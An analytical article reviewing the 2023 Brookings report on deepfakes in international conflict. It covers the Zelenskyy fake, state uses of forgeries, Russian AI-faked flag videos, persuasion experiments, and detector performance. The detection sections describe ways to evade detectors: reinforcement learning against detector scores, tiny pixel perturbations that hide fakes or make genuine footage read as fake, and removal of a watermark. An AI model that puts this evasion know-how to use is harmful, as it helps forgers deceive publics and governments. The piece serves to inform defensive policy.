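# "Deepfakes and International Conflict": the 2023 Brookings report and its guidance for states

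## What the report is and what it assumes about the technology

"Deepfakes and International Conflict" is a short policy report on how states and armed groups might use AI-generated forgeries against one another, and what democratic governments should do about it. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published it in January 2023. A deepfake is audio, video, an image or text made or altered with deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most recent AI, to appear genuine. Cropping a photograph or correcting its colours does not make it a deepfake. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a 2026 review by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, limits the term to media realistic enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where.

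### The Zelenskyy video

On 16 March 2022, nearly three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the systems of the television channel Ukraine 24. During a live news broadcast, they ran text along the bottom of the screen in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to urge Ukrainians to give up their weapons. A video with the same message circulated that day. It lasted about a minute and appeared briefly on the station's website, according to Connecticut Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted it, and users of the Russian social network VKontakte spread it further.

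Ukraine responded immediately. Ukraine 24 said "enemy hackers" were responsible, and Zelenskyy filmed a short reply calling the messages a childish provocation and promising that Ukraine would not lay down its arms. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake.

Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, open with this episode but date it to 2 March 2022, two weeks too early. Both news items they cite for it, a Telegraph clip and a WIRED article, are dated 17 March. The *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), dates the hack to 16 March and adds that, according to the file's metadata, the video was created that day, two hours before the Telegram upload.

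On 2 March the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might fake a surrender, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*. Balachuk (2022), in *Intelligence*, reported a similar warning from Ukrainian military intelligence on 3 March. The Brookings report probably mistakes the date of the warning for the date of the video. It also says Kyiv gave its warning before the war, but these warnings came about a week into it. The report presents Ukraine's conduct as a model of "pre-bunking", or warning an audience about a likely fake before it appears. The correct dates don't weaken that argument, because they still put the warning two weeks before the fake.

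The video was bad. Viewers noticed that the accent was off and that the head did not sit properly on the body, and Fortune (2022) reproduced a post by the journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh ranking it "among the worst of all time". Byman and colleagues still call it a turning point because it was the first high-profile use of a deepfake during an armed conflict. Their claim is about precedent rather than effect, and DFRLab's account records ridicule from Ukrainians and no surrenders. Reporting that week did not establish who made the video. Byman and colleagues treat it as Russia's, a plausible inference given who spread it.

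### The authors and their argument

Two of the four authors work on security policy and two on computer science. Daniel Byman was a professor at Georgetown University and a senior fellow at Brookings, and Chris Meserole directed research for the Brookings initiative on AI and emerging technology. V.S. Subrahmanian headed the Northwestern Security and AI Lab (NSAIL), and Chongyang Gao was one of his doctoral students at Northwestern University. The four wrote for officials. They thought public debate had focused on propaganda and neglected the narrower military and intelligence uses of deepfakes, as well as the awkward question of whether a democracy should ever make them.

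"Deepfakes and International Conflict" argues that cheap computing and freely available code have put convincing fakes of any leader, commander or soldier within reach of almost any party to a conflict. It concludes that states will therefore use them, and lists eight hostile purposes, from inventing a pretext for war to forging orders. According to the report, detection software works for now but will probably fail in the long run, so governments need ways to prove that their real messages are genuine. Democracies will also be tempted to use deepfakes. The report recommends that they avoid deepfake propaganda altogether, and that they hold a formal review across government, called a Deepfakes Equities Process, before using a fake against a high-profile target.

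Nearly all of this depends on the opening claim that good deepfakes are cheap and easy to make. If they were expensive or difficult, only a handful of capable intelligence services could make them, and the report would be much less urgent.

### How a GAN makes a fake

"Deepfakes and International Conflict" supports that claim by explaining the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method from 2014 that it describes as the typical way to make deepfake video. A GAN pairs two neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes a number on. Training repeatedly compares the network's final output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

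In the report's example, someone has a set of real pictures of the White House and wants synthetic ones. One network, the generator, starts by producing essentially random noise. The other, the discriminator, receives both real photographs and the generator's output and classifies each as real or synthetic, which is easy at first. The result goes back to the generator as an error signal that adjusts its weights, so its next picture is slightly more realistic. The two networks train in turns. Khan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection*, describe locking the weights of one while the other trains. The process stops when neither network improves further.

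Byman and colleagues write that the discriminator becomes "worse and worse", which is slightly misleading. The discriminator also keeps training, but its success rate falls because the fakes improve faster than it does. In the ideal case, it ends up assigning every picture a 50 percent chance of being real.

The generator learns features such as porticoes and columns from real photographs, through the discriminator, so nobody has to describe them. The forger needs examples, computing power and code, and developers often release the code under open licences. The report therefore treats data and hardware as the main constraints, ahead of expertise. According to the report, a government can usually gather the data within days.

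### TREAD

The report's evidence that a deepfake can imitate a particular person is TREAD (Terrorism Reduction with Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes), a research system from Subrahmanian's lab. In the demonstration video, Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, an Islamic State spokesman who was already dead, appears to say words that Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, spoke in a real recording. The system needs 15 to 20 minutes of video of one person speaking, plus an audio recording and a good photograph of the target. Training takes several hours and is done once for each pair of people. The target then appears to say, in his own voice, whatever the first person says on camera.

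The developers built TREAD from publicly available GAN code. Byman and colleagues conclude that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning could build a similar system, on hardware that may cost no more than $10,000, and that the intelligence agencies of almost any country could do so with little difficulty.

One demonstration by a specialist university lab is thin evidence. The authors report no test of whether viewers believed the Adnani video, so "highly realistic" is their own assessment of their work. They infer from the price and availability of the parts that virtually any country could do the same. That inference is sensible, but they did not test it, for example by giving the task to people without the lab's experience.

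NSAIL's 2022 fact sheet, *Terrorism Reduction with AI Deepfakes* (TREAD), lists Byman and Meserole among the project's participants, so they were not disinterested observers. The fact sheet presents the system as a possible counter-terrorism tool but adds that the videos are for demonstration only. The report describes TREAD's purpose more neutrally, as helping researchers understand how the technology might figure in future conflicts.

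### What has changed since 2023

"Deepfakes and International Conflict" credits the latest improvements to "a form of AI known as stable diffusion", and predicts in an endnote that its advances in turning text into images will soon reach video. (Stable Diffusion is, strictly, the name of one image generator; the method is diffusion.) The prediction about video was right. Khan and colleagues write that diffusion models have gradually replaced GANs as the primary technique for deepfake video, and *AttentionBender* (2026), a paper on artistic uses of video generators, describes diffusion as the dominant architecture in both commercial and open-source tools.

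Diffusion models use a single network rather than two competing ones. In training, the software adds random noise to real images in small steps, and the network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it estimates, step by step, guided by a written prompt or a photograph. Video generators apply the same procedure to a whole block of frames at once, usually in compressed form to reduce computation.

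Gazis and colleagues distinguish closed-world generation, where a model is trained on one specific target, from open-world generation, where a large general model can depict almost anything with little effort from the user. TREAD was a closed-world system that had to be trained again for each new pair of people. With a general model, the developer has already done the training, and the user supplies a sentence or a picture. *TriDF* (2025), a benchmark for deepfake detection, covers methods that animate a single still image and methods that clone a voice, often from a minimal audio sample.

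For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at an official briefing or in a studio. They used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Three are open models that anyone can download. On a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor, a clip took about 33 minutes with Alibaba's Wan 2.2, 12 minutes with Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 3 minutes with a slimmed-down version of Lightricks' LTX 2.3. The other four are commercial, and the researchers used them through one paid website.

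Clips from LTX, the fastest open model, were the hardest for people to detect, though detection software did comparatively well against them. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, identified as fake only 25.2% of the LTX clips that started from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so they found the LTX clips about as credible as real footage. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, which made them easier to fake convincingly than a minute-long presidential address would be.

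The cost is less certain because Shykula and colleagues give no prices. Buying an H200, a data-center processor, may well cost more than the report's $10,000. But cloud companies rent such processors by the hour, and the open models needed only about 440 processor-hours for 1,626 clips, or about 16 minutes each. Khan and colleagues claim that free tools and consumer-grade computers are enough, but they did not measure this. Running an open model still takes some technical competence, while using a commercial one requires only a payment and a description of the scene.

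The platform's restrictions kept Shykula and colleagues from making clips of official statements with the commercial generators. An intelligence service running a downloaded model on its own hardware does not face those restrictions.

Sound helped reveal that the Zelenskyy video was fake, and audio tools have also improved since. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), from the video company HeyGen, describes a system that clones a voice from an everyday recording and matches its delivery and acoustics to the setting shown, so that a speaker in a cathedral no longer sounds like someone on a phone. In a blind test, users who had cloned their own voices preferred it to a rival product, ElevenLabs v4, in 62% of votes. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and a preference for one clone over another does not show that either would fool the speaker's colleagues.

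Older techniques remain in use. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities detect deepfakes, used a face-swapping model that needs only one photograph of the target. The researchers chose it because it also underlies Haotian AI, a real-time package that its sellers market for fraud. Live impersonation is getting cheaper too. *No Distillation Needed* (2026), which presents a method for animating talking heads in real time, acknowledges that the method lowers the cost of misuse. The method produces only facial and head movements, however, and relies on other software to generate the photorealistic picture.

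The report's technical description is out of date, but its premise is stronger than it was in 2023. Making a deepfake used to take several hours of training for each target. It now takes minutes, with no new training, and no longer requires a background in machine learning. *Deepfake Challenges 'Will Only Grow'*, Northwestern Engineering's announcement of the report, relayed the authors' advice that militaries should assume rivals could fake any leader "within minutes". The report's own figures did not support that timing when it was published, but it is now about right for short clips.

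The range of possible fakes has also widened. TREAD could make a known person appear to say things they never said. A text-to-video model can invent the whole scene, which in wartime could be a troop movement or an atrocity that never took place. Gazis and colleagues describe this change as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events.

Two of the report's inferences hold up less well. Byman and colleagues expected forgers to beat each new detector by using it as the discriminator in a GAN and retraining the generator against it. A standard diffusion model has no discriminator to replace, so this method does not carry over directly. They also thought the greatest danger came, "for now", from technically advanced states such as Russia and from states such as Saudi Arabia that could buy the skill. That skill no longer separates those states from weaker ones, or from private individuals,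 when a website sells it to anyone. Getting a fake in front of the right audience can still be difficult, and in March 2022 it required hacking a national broadcaster.

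## How deepfakes could start or worsen a conflict

The eight hostile uses that Byman and colleagues list depend on deceiving different people. A forged order works only if soldiers believe it and act on it, but a government can use a deepfake it knows is false as a pretext for war, because the audience it needs to convince is its own public and other states. The report does not draw this distinction, but it matters for judging which of the eight uses could start a war between two states.

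### Pretexts for war

The first use of deepfakes the report lists is legitimising wars and uprisings. The main precedent is from 1939, when SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a German radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany, which gave Berlin an excuse to invade Poland. Hitler had already decided to invade, and the broadcast was meant to make Germans and foreign governments accept the war as self-defence. In the report's modern example, a fake recording would appear to reveal an enemy's invasion plan, and the aggressor would claim to be pre-empting it.

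Worse, the same recording could persuade a government that an attack really is coming, so that it strikes first. The forger would then have to deceive the people who decide on war, and might be a third party who wants two rivals to fight. Byman and colleagues do not separate this danger from the ordinary pretext, and they give no example of a government tricked into a war it did not want.

The report's second precedent is Qatar. In May 2017 hackers spread invented quotations from the country's emir, and several Gulf states then began a confrontation with it. The report doesn't say whether the quotations caused the break, but they probably did not. The report's own source, a letter that The Guardian published on 30 May 2017, called the quotations false, so Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt had ample warning before they cut relations on 5 June. The demands they issued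 later that month, such as closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera and reducing ties with Iran, concerned disputes that were years old. A government provoked by the quotations would have had a reason to stop once it learned they were fake, but these four kept up the boycott until January 2021.

To incite an uprising, a forger needs to deceive ordinary people, who might then join or shelter insurgents. The report uses an example from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron: a fake video of an American general burning a Koran. Such a video might incite an uprising even if no government believed it, and a correction from Washington would do little to persuade people who already distrusted American troops.

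### False orders, and real orders that soldiers ignore

A falsified order has to deceive soldiers or junior commanders into surrendering, retreating or leaving a strong position. The fake Zelenskyy video was an attempt at this. Byman and colleagues also raise the possibility of a fake video in which a leader orders the launch of chemical weapons that do not exist. They do not explain its purpose, but it would presumably be aimed at foreign governments, which might believe the weapons were real and respond.

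A fake order to attack would be more dangerous than a fake order to surrender, and forgers have tried something close to it. In April 2024, amid confrontations with China in the South China Sea, a recording appeared on a public video site in which a cloned voice of Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. told the armed forces to act against a foreign country. His communications office said it was fake, and the armed forces did not act on it. A recording posted publicly does not look much like a military order, and a soldier would have to ignore the chain of command to obey it. Chinese officials or the Philippine public might have been easier to deceive.

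Deepfakes can also make people doubt real information, a risk Byman and colleagues call "sowing confusion". Soldiers and civilians who have learned to suspect fakes may disregard a genuine instruction, and news organisations may hold back a true story. The report's example is Gabon, where President Ali Bongo gave a stiff, expressionless video address after a long absence. Critics questioned whether he could still govern, and soldiers attempted a coup in January 2019. Byman and colleagues concede that the address may have been genuine and the president simply ill. Bongo had suffered a stroke the previous October, so the plotters had a motive whether or not they thought the video was fake. The case shows how doubt can spread without a proven fake, but it is weak evidence that deepfakes cause coups, and it involved no other state.

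### Alliances, leaders and morale

To divide allies, a forger must deceive the public or officials in one country about what another country's leaders think of them. The deceived country might then withhold troops, money or bases. According to the report, the KGB caused widespread anger during the Cold War by circulating forged American documents that called for using nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO members. A deepfake might show a leader laughing at an ally's casualties. Divisions like these could contribute indirectly to a war if an adversary came to think the alliance would not defend one of its members.

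The remaining four uses mostly wear down a country's ability to fight:

| Use | Who must be deceived | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the ranks | Soldiers, about their commanders' contempt for them or the hopelessness of the war | Lose the will to fight |
| Undermining popular support | Civilians, about abuses, looting or cowardice by their own side | Withhold recruits and money, or stop feeding and sheltering insurgents |
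| Polarising societies | Rival groups within a country, for example through fake police violence | Turn on one another and lose confidence in their leaders |
| Discrediting leaders | Voters, supporters and foreign partners | Withdraw their support |

A forger can also benefit from the target's denial. The report describes an American operation that sent East Germany's foreign customers forged letters from its trade ministry, saying that economic problems prevented it from taking orders. East Germany denounced the letters, but because it did not know who had received them, it had to write to every customer, including those who had never heard of the problem. Byman and colleagues suggest that a forger could plan a series of deepfakes the same way, using a leader's denial of one to set up the next.

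In most of these precedents, the forgers used uniforms, invented quotations and false letterheads rather than deepfakes. The report also mentions a conventionally manipulated video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. These cases show that governments find deception worth the effort, but they don't show how much a realistic video adds. The report predicts that realistic video will make such efforts "much more powerful", but it offers no measurement of the effect.

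### How often it would work

"Deepfakes and International Conflict" says that deepfakes "will often fail", and cites the historian Thomas Rid, whose work shows that influence operations have mixed results. Audiences will also become more sceptical as they learn about deepfakes, although this scepticism makes them doubt real messages too. The report gives no probabilities for any of the eight uses it lists, so it is better evidence that states will try them than of how often they will succeed.

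The Brookings report discusses invented provocations, but it does not analyse a nuclear crisis or a leader with only minutes to judge a recording. Its only advice on timing is that analysts should slow down and verify what they see. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) nevertheless cites the report, together with a 2022 article by James Johnson on inadvertent nuclear escalation, for the claim that deepfakes can "compress the time available for crisis decision-making between states".

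Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers partly because leaders had hours to decide and reliable ways to talk to each other. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and officials had to assess each one before ruling it out. AI-generated disinformation could make crisis communication harder, and Kempkey and colleagues consider it "somewhat likely" that local wars will lead to war between great powers more often, though perhaps only slightly.

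The argument about time is plausible because a fake only has to be believed until the leader decides. Exposing a forgery within two hours is too late if the leader has only ten minutes. But a government deciding whether it is under nuclear attack also has radar and satellites, so a fake video would be most dangerous if it seemed to explain something they had already detected.

### Flags over towns that Russia had not taken

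"Deepfakes and International Conflict" describes a scenario in which a fake image of enemy soldiers raising a flag in a captured city convinces the defenders that their position is hopeless and makes them flee. Russian sources now produce many videos like this, which comes close to the scenario, but the videos are mainly for audiences other than the defenders.

From at least September 2025, Russian soldiers slipped into contested Ukrainian settlements to display flags for the camera, exploiting independent analysts' use of such footage to map the front. In 2026 some sources stopped sending soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes how these sources combine footage of a real settlement with AI-generated soldiers and flags. Because the buildings are real, an analyst who matches them to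 a map will get the correct location even though the soldiers and flags are fake.

The institute, a Washington research organisation that tracks the war, found at least 35 suspected videos between 1 June and 30 August 2026: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them as AI-altered with high confidence, and the institute thinks the true total is higher. It says the practice began at scale in June, but Kyiv Post described an earlier video in which Ukraine's 81st Air Assault Brigade supposedly surrendered and raised a Russian flag in Piskunivka. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation called it an AI fabrication.

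Many of the fakes are crude. In one video, set in Bilyi Kolodiaz in the Kharkiv region, an impossibly tall soldier suddenly disappears. In another, a flag melts into a roof. The makers hide such errors with quick cuts, zooms and sweeping camera movements. The detection software linked some footage to two video generators, Sora from OpenAI and Seedance from the Chinese company ByteDance.

Some Russian units may be publishing the videos to persuade their own military leadership that they have met the Kremlin's deadlines, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute has seen suspected fakes featuring at least ten regiments and brigades. One military blogger credited the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade with taking seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. A Ukrainian observer had reported in March that the brigade's parent army had investigated it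 and found that it exaggerated its gains, so its false reporting began before these videos.

The Bilyi Kolodiaz video, which appeared on 27 July, credited the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment with taking the village. Three days later, a source that covers Russia's northern forces claimed that the forces' commander had dismissed the head of the regiment and one of its battalion commanders. If so, the fake did not fool the senior command for long. Yet about a week after the video, Russia's defence ministry announced that it had taken the village, while Ukraine's General Staff said Russian troops were still 10 kilometres away, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation.

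The military analyst Rob Lee reported the separate dismissal of a regiment commander near Dobropillia on 5 December 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relays the institute's view that, if the report is true, the dismissal could be an isolated case rather than a serious attempt to stop false reporting.

The practice continues, and it is not limited to flags. On 15 November, a Russian blogger posted a clip that supposedly showed an artillery strike in Druzhkivka. The institute considers it AI-doctored, according to Katola (2026) in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*.

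### Whether the videos changed any decisions

The best evidence that false reports affect Russian planning comes from Dobropillia. In October 2026, field commanders told Vladimir Putin that they had captured the city, and the defence ministry circulated a clip of a soldier waving a flag from a damaged building. Ruslan Leviev, an open-source investigator, concluded that the clip was fake because the flag suddenly changes position on its pole. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced the capture, Ukrainian troops still held their lines in the city.

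An unnamed source told the Financial Times that once a false claim has passed up the chain of command, commanders give their next orders on the assumption that Russian troops hold the ground and can advance from it. That would be a military decision based on a deception, although the deceivers and the victims are on the same side. But the source was talking about false reports in general and did not say that a video had convinced anyone.

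A Ukrainian corps commander, Oleksandr Bakulin, made a similar claim about Kostiantynivka in June. He said Russian commanders had already reported taking the town and were now attacking to "make it a reality", according to thepublic.info's *Russians are using AI to fabricate videos claiming success in Kostiantynivka*. Bakulin is a general on the opposing side, and here too the false report is enough to explain the attacks without the video. Russian commanders were also misleading Putin before the summer's wave of AI videos. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) cites reporting that officers' "rosy picture" of the war had led him to believe Russia could win. The videos probably support lies that officers would have passed up the chain of command anyway.

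Byman and colleagues partly anticipated this. They cite Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, who argue that authoritarian governments lack honest feedback and so risk an AI-fuelled "spiral of delusion". The report suggests that a foreign adversary might feed such a spiral, but in Russia's case its own units seem to be doing so.

Troops in a town usually have better evidence of who controls it than a Telegram video. The Institute for the Study of War does not report any Ukrainian unit abandoning a position because of a fake flag, and on 31 August Ukraine still controlled most of the settlements in the videos.

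At least four suspected or assessed fakes from Kostiantynivka appeared on 3 and 4 July, while Putin was making exaggerated claims about the town. A Kremlin aide said Putin stressed its capture in a call with Donald Trump on 4 July. The institute believes Moscow wants Washington to accept Russian claims to land that Russia has not taken, which would make the videos part of an attempt to divide allies. It offers no evidence that the videos influenced American policy. It describes them both as a grassroots effort by units and bloggers and as part of a deliberate campaign. Both descriptions could be true if the ministry reposts what units send it, as it did with several clips.

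Other wartime fakes have targeted morale. In November 2025, as Russian troops closed in on Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-generated videos showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping on their way to the front. AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war* found them in posts in Greek, Romanian, Polish and several other languages, and in a Serbian tabloid, so much of the audience was outside Ukraine. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined a video of a sobbing conscript who says he is 23, two years below Ukraine's minimum conscription age. His face belonged to a Russian video streamer. The clip seems to have first appeared on a TikTok account whose most popular video had over 2.1 million views. A researcher told AFP that the effect of a single fake is hard to measure, but that repetition may change people's perceptions.

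During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a faked video also showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. As with the Ukrainian and Philippine cases, there is no public evidence that the video changed another state's military decisions.

### Whether fake video changes opinions

Experiments give a better idea of how a fake affects viewers. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, tested two deepfakes on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a genuine political speech or a deepfake, and questioned them three times within a week in 2021 (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers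 realize they are fake*). The American fake made Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among people who had supported them. In the United States, seeing the video twice hurt the politician's reputation more without making the message more credible. A fact-check made viewers believe the video even less but did not restore the politician's reputation, and a media-literacy warning beforehand had almost no effect. However, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, and the videos did not change viewers' wider political beliefs.

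A smaller experiment, *Beyond Credibility*, had similar results. Its 802 participants saw a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a genuine video in a false context, all with the same politician and the same false message. Viewers found the deepfake hard to believe, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician.

These results make discrediting leaders and dividing allies look more feasible than the failure of the Zelenskyy video did, because a fake can do some harm even when viewers doubt it. They offer less evidence that forged orders would work, since a soldier who thinks the video is probably fake has little reason to surrender. A temporary drop in reputation could still matter if it came just before an alliance vote or during a mutiny, but the experiments surveyed civilians in peacetime.

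Video also seems to have only a modest advantage over older methods. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make new deepfakes, and found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) extends the comparison to foreign policy with a preregistered experiment that presented information as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone or a short text. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest changes in policy preferences. All three longer versions did better than the short text on every measure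 except attentiveness.

*Let's Get Reel* tested video as a way of presenting a survey scenario. It did not test fake videos passed off as recordings of real events, which could be more persuasive than this result implies because they look like proof. But the KGB's forged documents and the invented quotations attributed to the emir were text, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they would have had a very different effect as videos.

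## How the report says states should defend themselves

Because Byman and colleagues expect detection software to fail eventually, most of their defensive advice is about proving that real messages are real.

The simplest detection method in the report is to check a file's metadata for GPS coordinates that the camera stored and a careless forger may have forgotten to remove. Other methods examine the border between a face and its background, where a pasted face may blend badly, or look for the faint traces that a particular camera leaves in its footage. Software can also track landmark points, such as the tip of the nose and the centre of each eye, and check whether they fit together and match the spoken audio. Byman and colleagues thought some of these methods worked well in 2023.

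### How a forger can absorb a new detector

Suppose a company releases a detector that recognises fakes by a blurred edge around the face. A forger using a GAN, in which a generator is trained to fool a discriminator, can replace the discriminator with the new detector and resume training. At first the detector catches nearly every fake. Each time it does, training adjusts the generator's weights towards cleaner edges, until the detector can no longer distinguish the fakes from real video. The company then has to find another clue, and the forger repeats the process. The report compares this to the contest between antivirus firms and malware writers. It predicts that detection will eventually become impossible, or will need too much computing power to work quickly on a large scale.

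With a diffusion model, a forger can get a similar result through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. The model made a group of images for each prompt, two detectors scored how real each image looked, and another program checked that it matched the prompt. Training then made the model more likely to produce images like those that scored above the group's average.

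One of the two detectors used in training gave the generator's images an average 21% probability of being real before training and 38% afterwards. The average from another detector, not used in training, also rose, from 15% to 32%, so learning to fool some detectors helped against another. That detector still rated the typical image as more likely fake than real, and the researchers wanted realistic pictures rather than deception. But their method needs only a detector's scores, so a forger could probably use it against any detector that accepts unlimited uploads, which is a good reason for governments to keep their best detectors private.

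### How well detectors work now

Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors on their 2026 clips of people speaking to a camera. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50%. The nine had scored between 76% and 94% on an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces, but on the new clips the best scored 69.7% and several were close to 50%.

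The detectors had learned from older fakes, and fakes from the new generators did not have the same flaws, though nobody had trained those generators to beat the detectors. Ordinary progress in video generation therefore had much of the effect that the report predicted forgers would achieve deliberately. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator, its average score rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, but when they used clips from another, it fell to 72.3%.

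Results for still images are worse. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), none of 12 detectors caught more than 13.5% of modern fakes when set to wrongly flag 5% of real images. An analyst who used the best detector on 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, would catch about seven fakes and wrongly flag about 48 real ones.

Newer detectors can do much better. For *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 clips of invented politicians. On the measure Shykula and colleagues used, published detectors scored at most 78.1%, while the researchers' own detector, Tau-Anchor, scored 94.1%. However, whoever uploads a clip can alter it to evade detection. Changing each pixel by no more than one step on its 256-step brightness scale hid nearly every fake from detectors not designed to resist such attacks. Tau-Anchor still flagged 66.8% of the fakes after a change of two steps.

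The same trick can also be used against real footage. A one-step change made four published detectors flag nearly every real clip as fake. A state accused of an atrocity could download the genuine footage, alter it invisibly and circulate a copy that detectors would label fake.

Detectors also need constant maintenance. The US defence research agency DARPA requested $18 million for its detection programme, SemaFor, in the 2024 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023). *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) concluded that detectors from universities and government were not effective enough against real political deepfakes. It noted that SemaFor had ended and its detectors might no longer receive updates.

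Deepfake detection has so far become less reliable, as the report forecast, though it can still catch careless forgeries. A state should not rely on a detector to decide whether a video of a missile launch is real.

### What the report recommends instead

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Governments | Authenticate official messages, and warn the public about likely fakes before they appear |
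| Intelligence agencies | Keep a record of where each recording came from and who has handled it |
| Military commands | Confirm orders through a separate source, such as a verification code |
| Analysts | Slow down, verify, and be especially suspicious of information from a single source |
| Journalists | State how confident they are, as intelligence assessments do |
| The public | Learn to judge digital media critically |

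The report does not say who would teach the public, or how. It does acknowledge that its advice to analysts has a drawback, because less careful analysts will publish their opinions while the careful ones are checking a video, and more people may come to believe the fake.

The report also does not explain how to authenticate a video, but the usual method is a digital signature. Software reduces the file to a short string of characters and signs that string with a secret key that only the government holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one frame. As Gazis and colleagues explain, such methods check where a video came from instead of whether it looks fake. A better generator therefore does not defeat them. But a signature cannot show that a statement is true, and it only helps people who check it.

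### A fake order to retreat

Verification codes are the most practical of these recommendations. Suppose an infantry company holding a bridge gets a radio order to fall back, spoken in a perfect copy of the brigade commander's voice. Without a code, the captain can judge the order only by the voice and may give up the bridge.

When orders are authenticated by code, the captain asks the caller for the next entry on a list that headquarters delivered by hand. The forger cannot supply it, however good the voice is, so the company stays where it is. Each entry must work only once, or an eavesdropper could reuse a code from an earlier order. The system fails if the enemy captures the list, and it does not help if a fake deceives the brigade commander into sending a properly coded order to retreat.

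If a genuine order already includes its code, checking it takes seconds. Calling headquarters back on a second channel might take five minutes. If the enemy will reach the company's escape route in 15 minutes and the withdrawal takes 10, the call uses up all the spare time.

The enemy may also jam the second channel, so the army has to decide in advance what units should do with an order they cannot confirm. If they always hold their position, a forger cannot make them retreat, but jamming can stop them from obeying a real order to escape. If they obey after ten minutes of silence, a forger only has to jam the channel for ten minutes. Byman and colleagues do not discuss this choice and say only that information from a separate source might be necessary. Armies used challenge-and-reply codes on the radio long before deepfakes, so the advice mostly means using them even when a voice or face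 is familiar.

### What governments have adopted

New laws mostly require people to label synthetic media, which is different from authenticating genuine media. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the European Union's labelling rules, under Article 50 of its AI Act, start in August 2026, with a December deadline for marking the output of systems already on the market. India's labelling rules took effect on 20 February 2026, and it introduced a three-hour takedown deadline that month. The same work notes that such laws are hard to enforce against producers in other countries.

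A hostile intelligence service would ignore them. Cakiroglu and colleagues made their fakes with open video generators partly because those generators add no mark that a detector could rely on. Users of one open image generator can remove its watermark by editing a single line of code.

Progress on authentication has been slower. Content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, exist, but few organisations use them, as anlen and Alimardani note in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026). They suggest photo agencies could start by requiring these credentials.

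### When people doubt what is real

The report concedes that people who learn to doubt fakes may also doubt genuine messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) cites early experiments in which deepfakes were more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

The wording of a warning matters. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone admitting guilt. A specific warning beforehand that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it, even among people who believed the warning. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make people more likely to identify the video as fake, but it did make them less likely to think the person guilty, and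 it would probably have caused some of the same doubt about a real confession.

These results favour Ukraine's approach to pre-bunking over general campaigns about deepfakes. Ukraine warned specifically about a fake surrender, which gave people little reason to distrust Zelenskyy's other messages.

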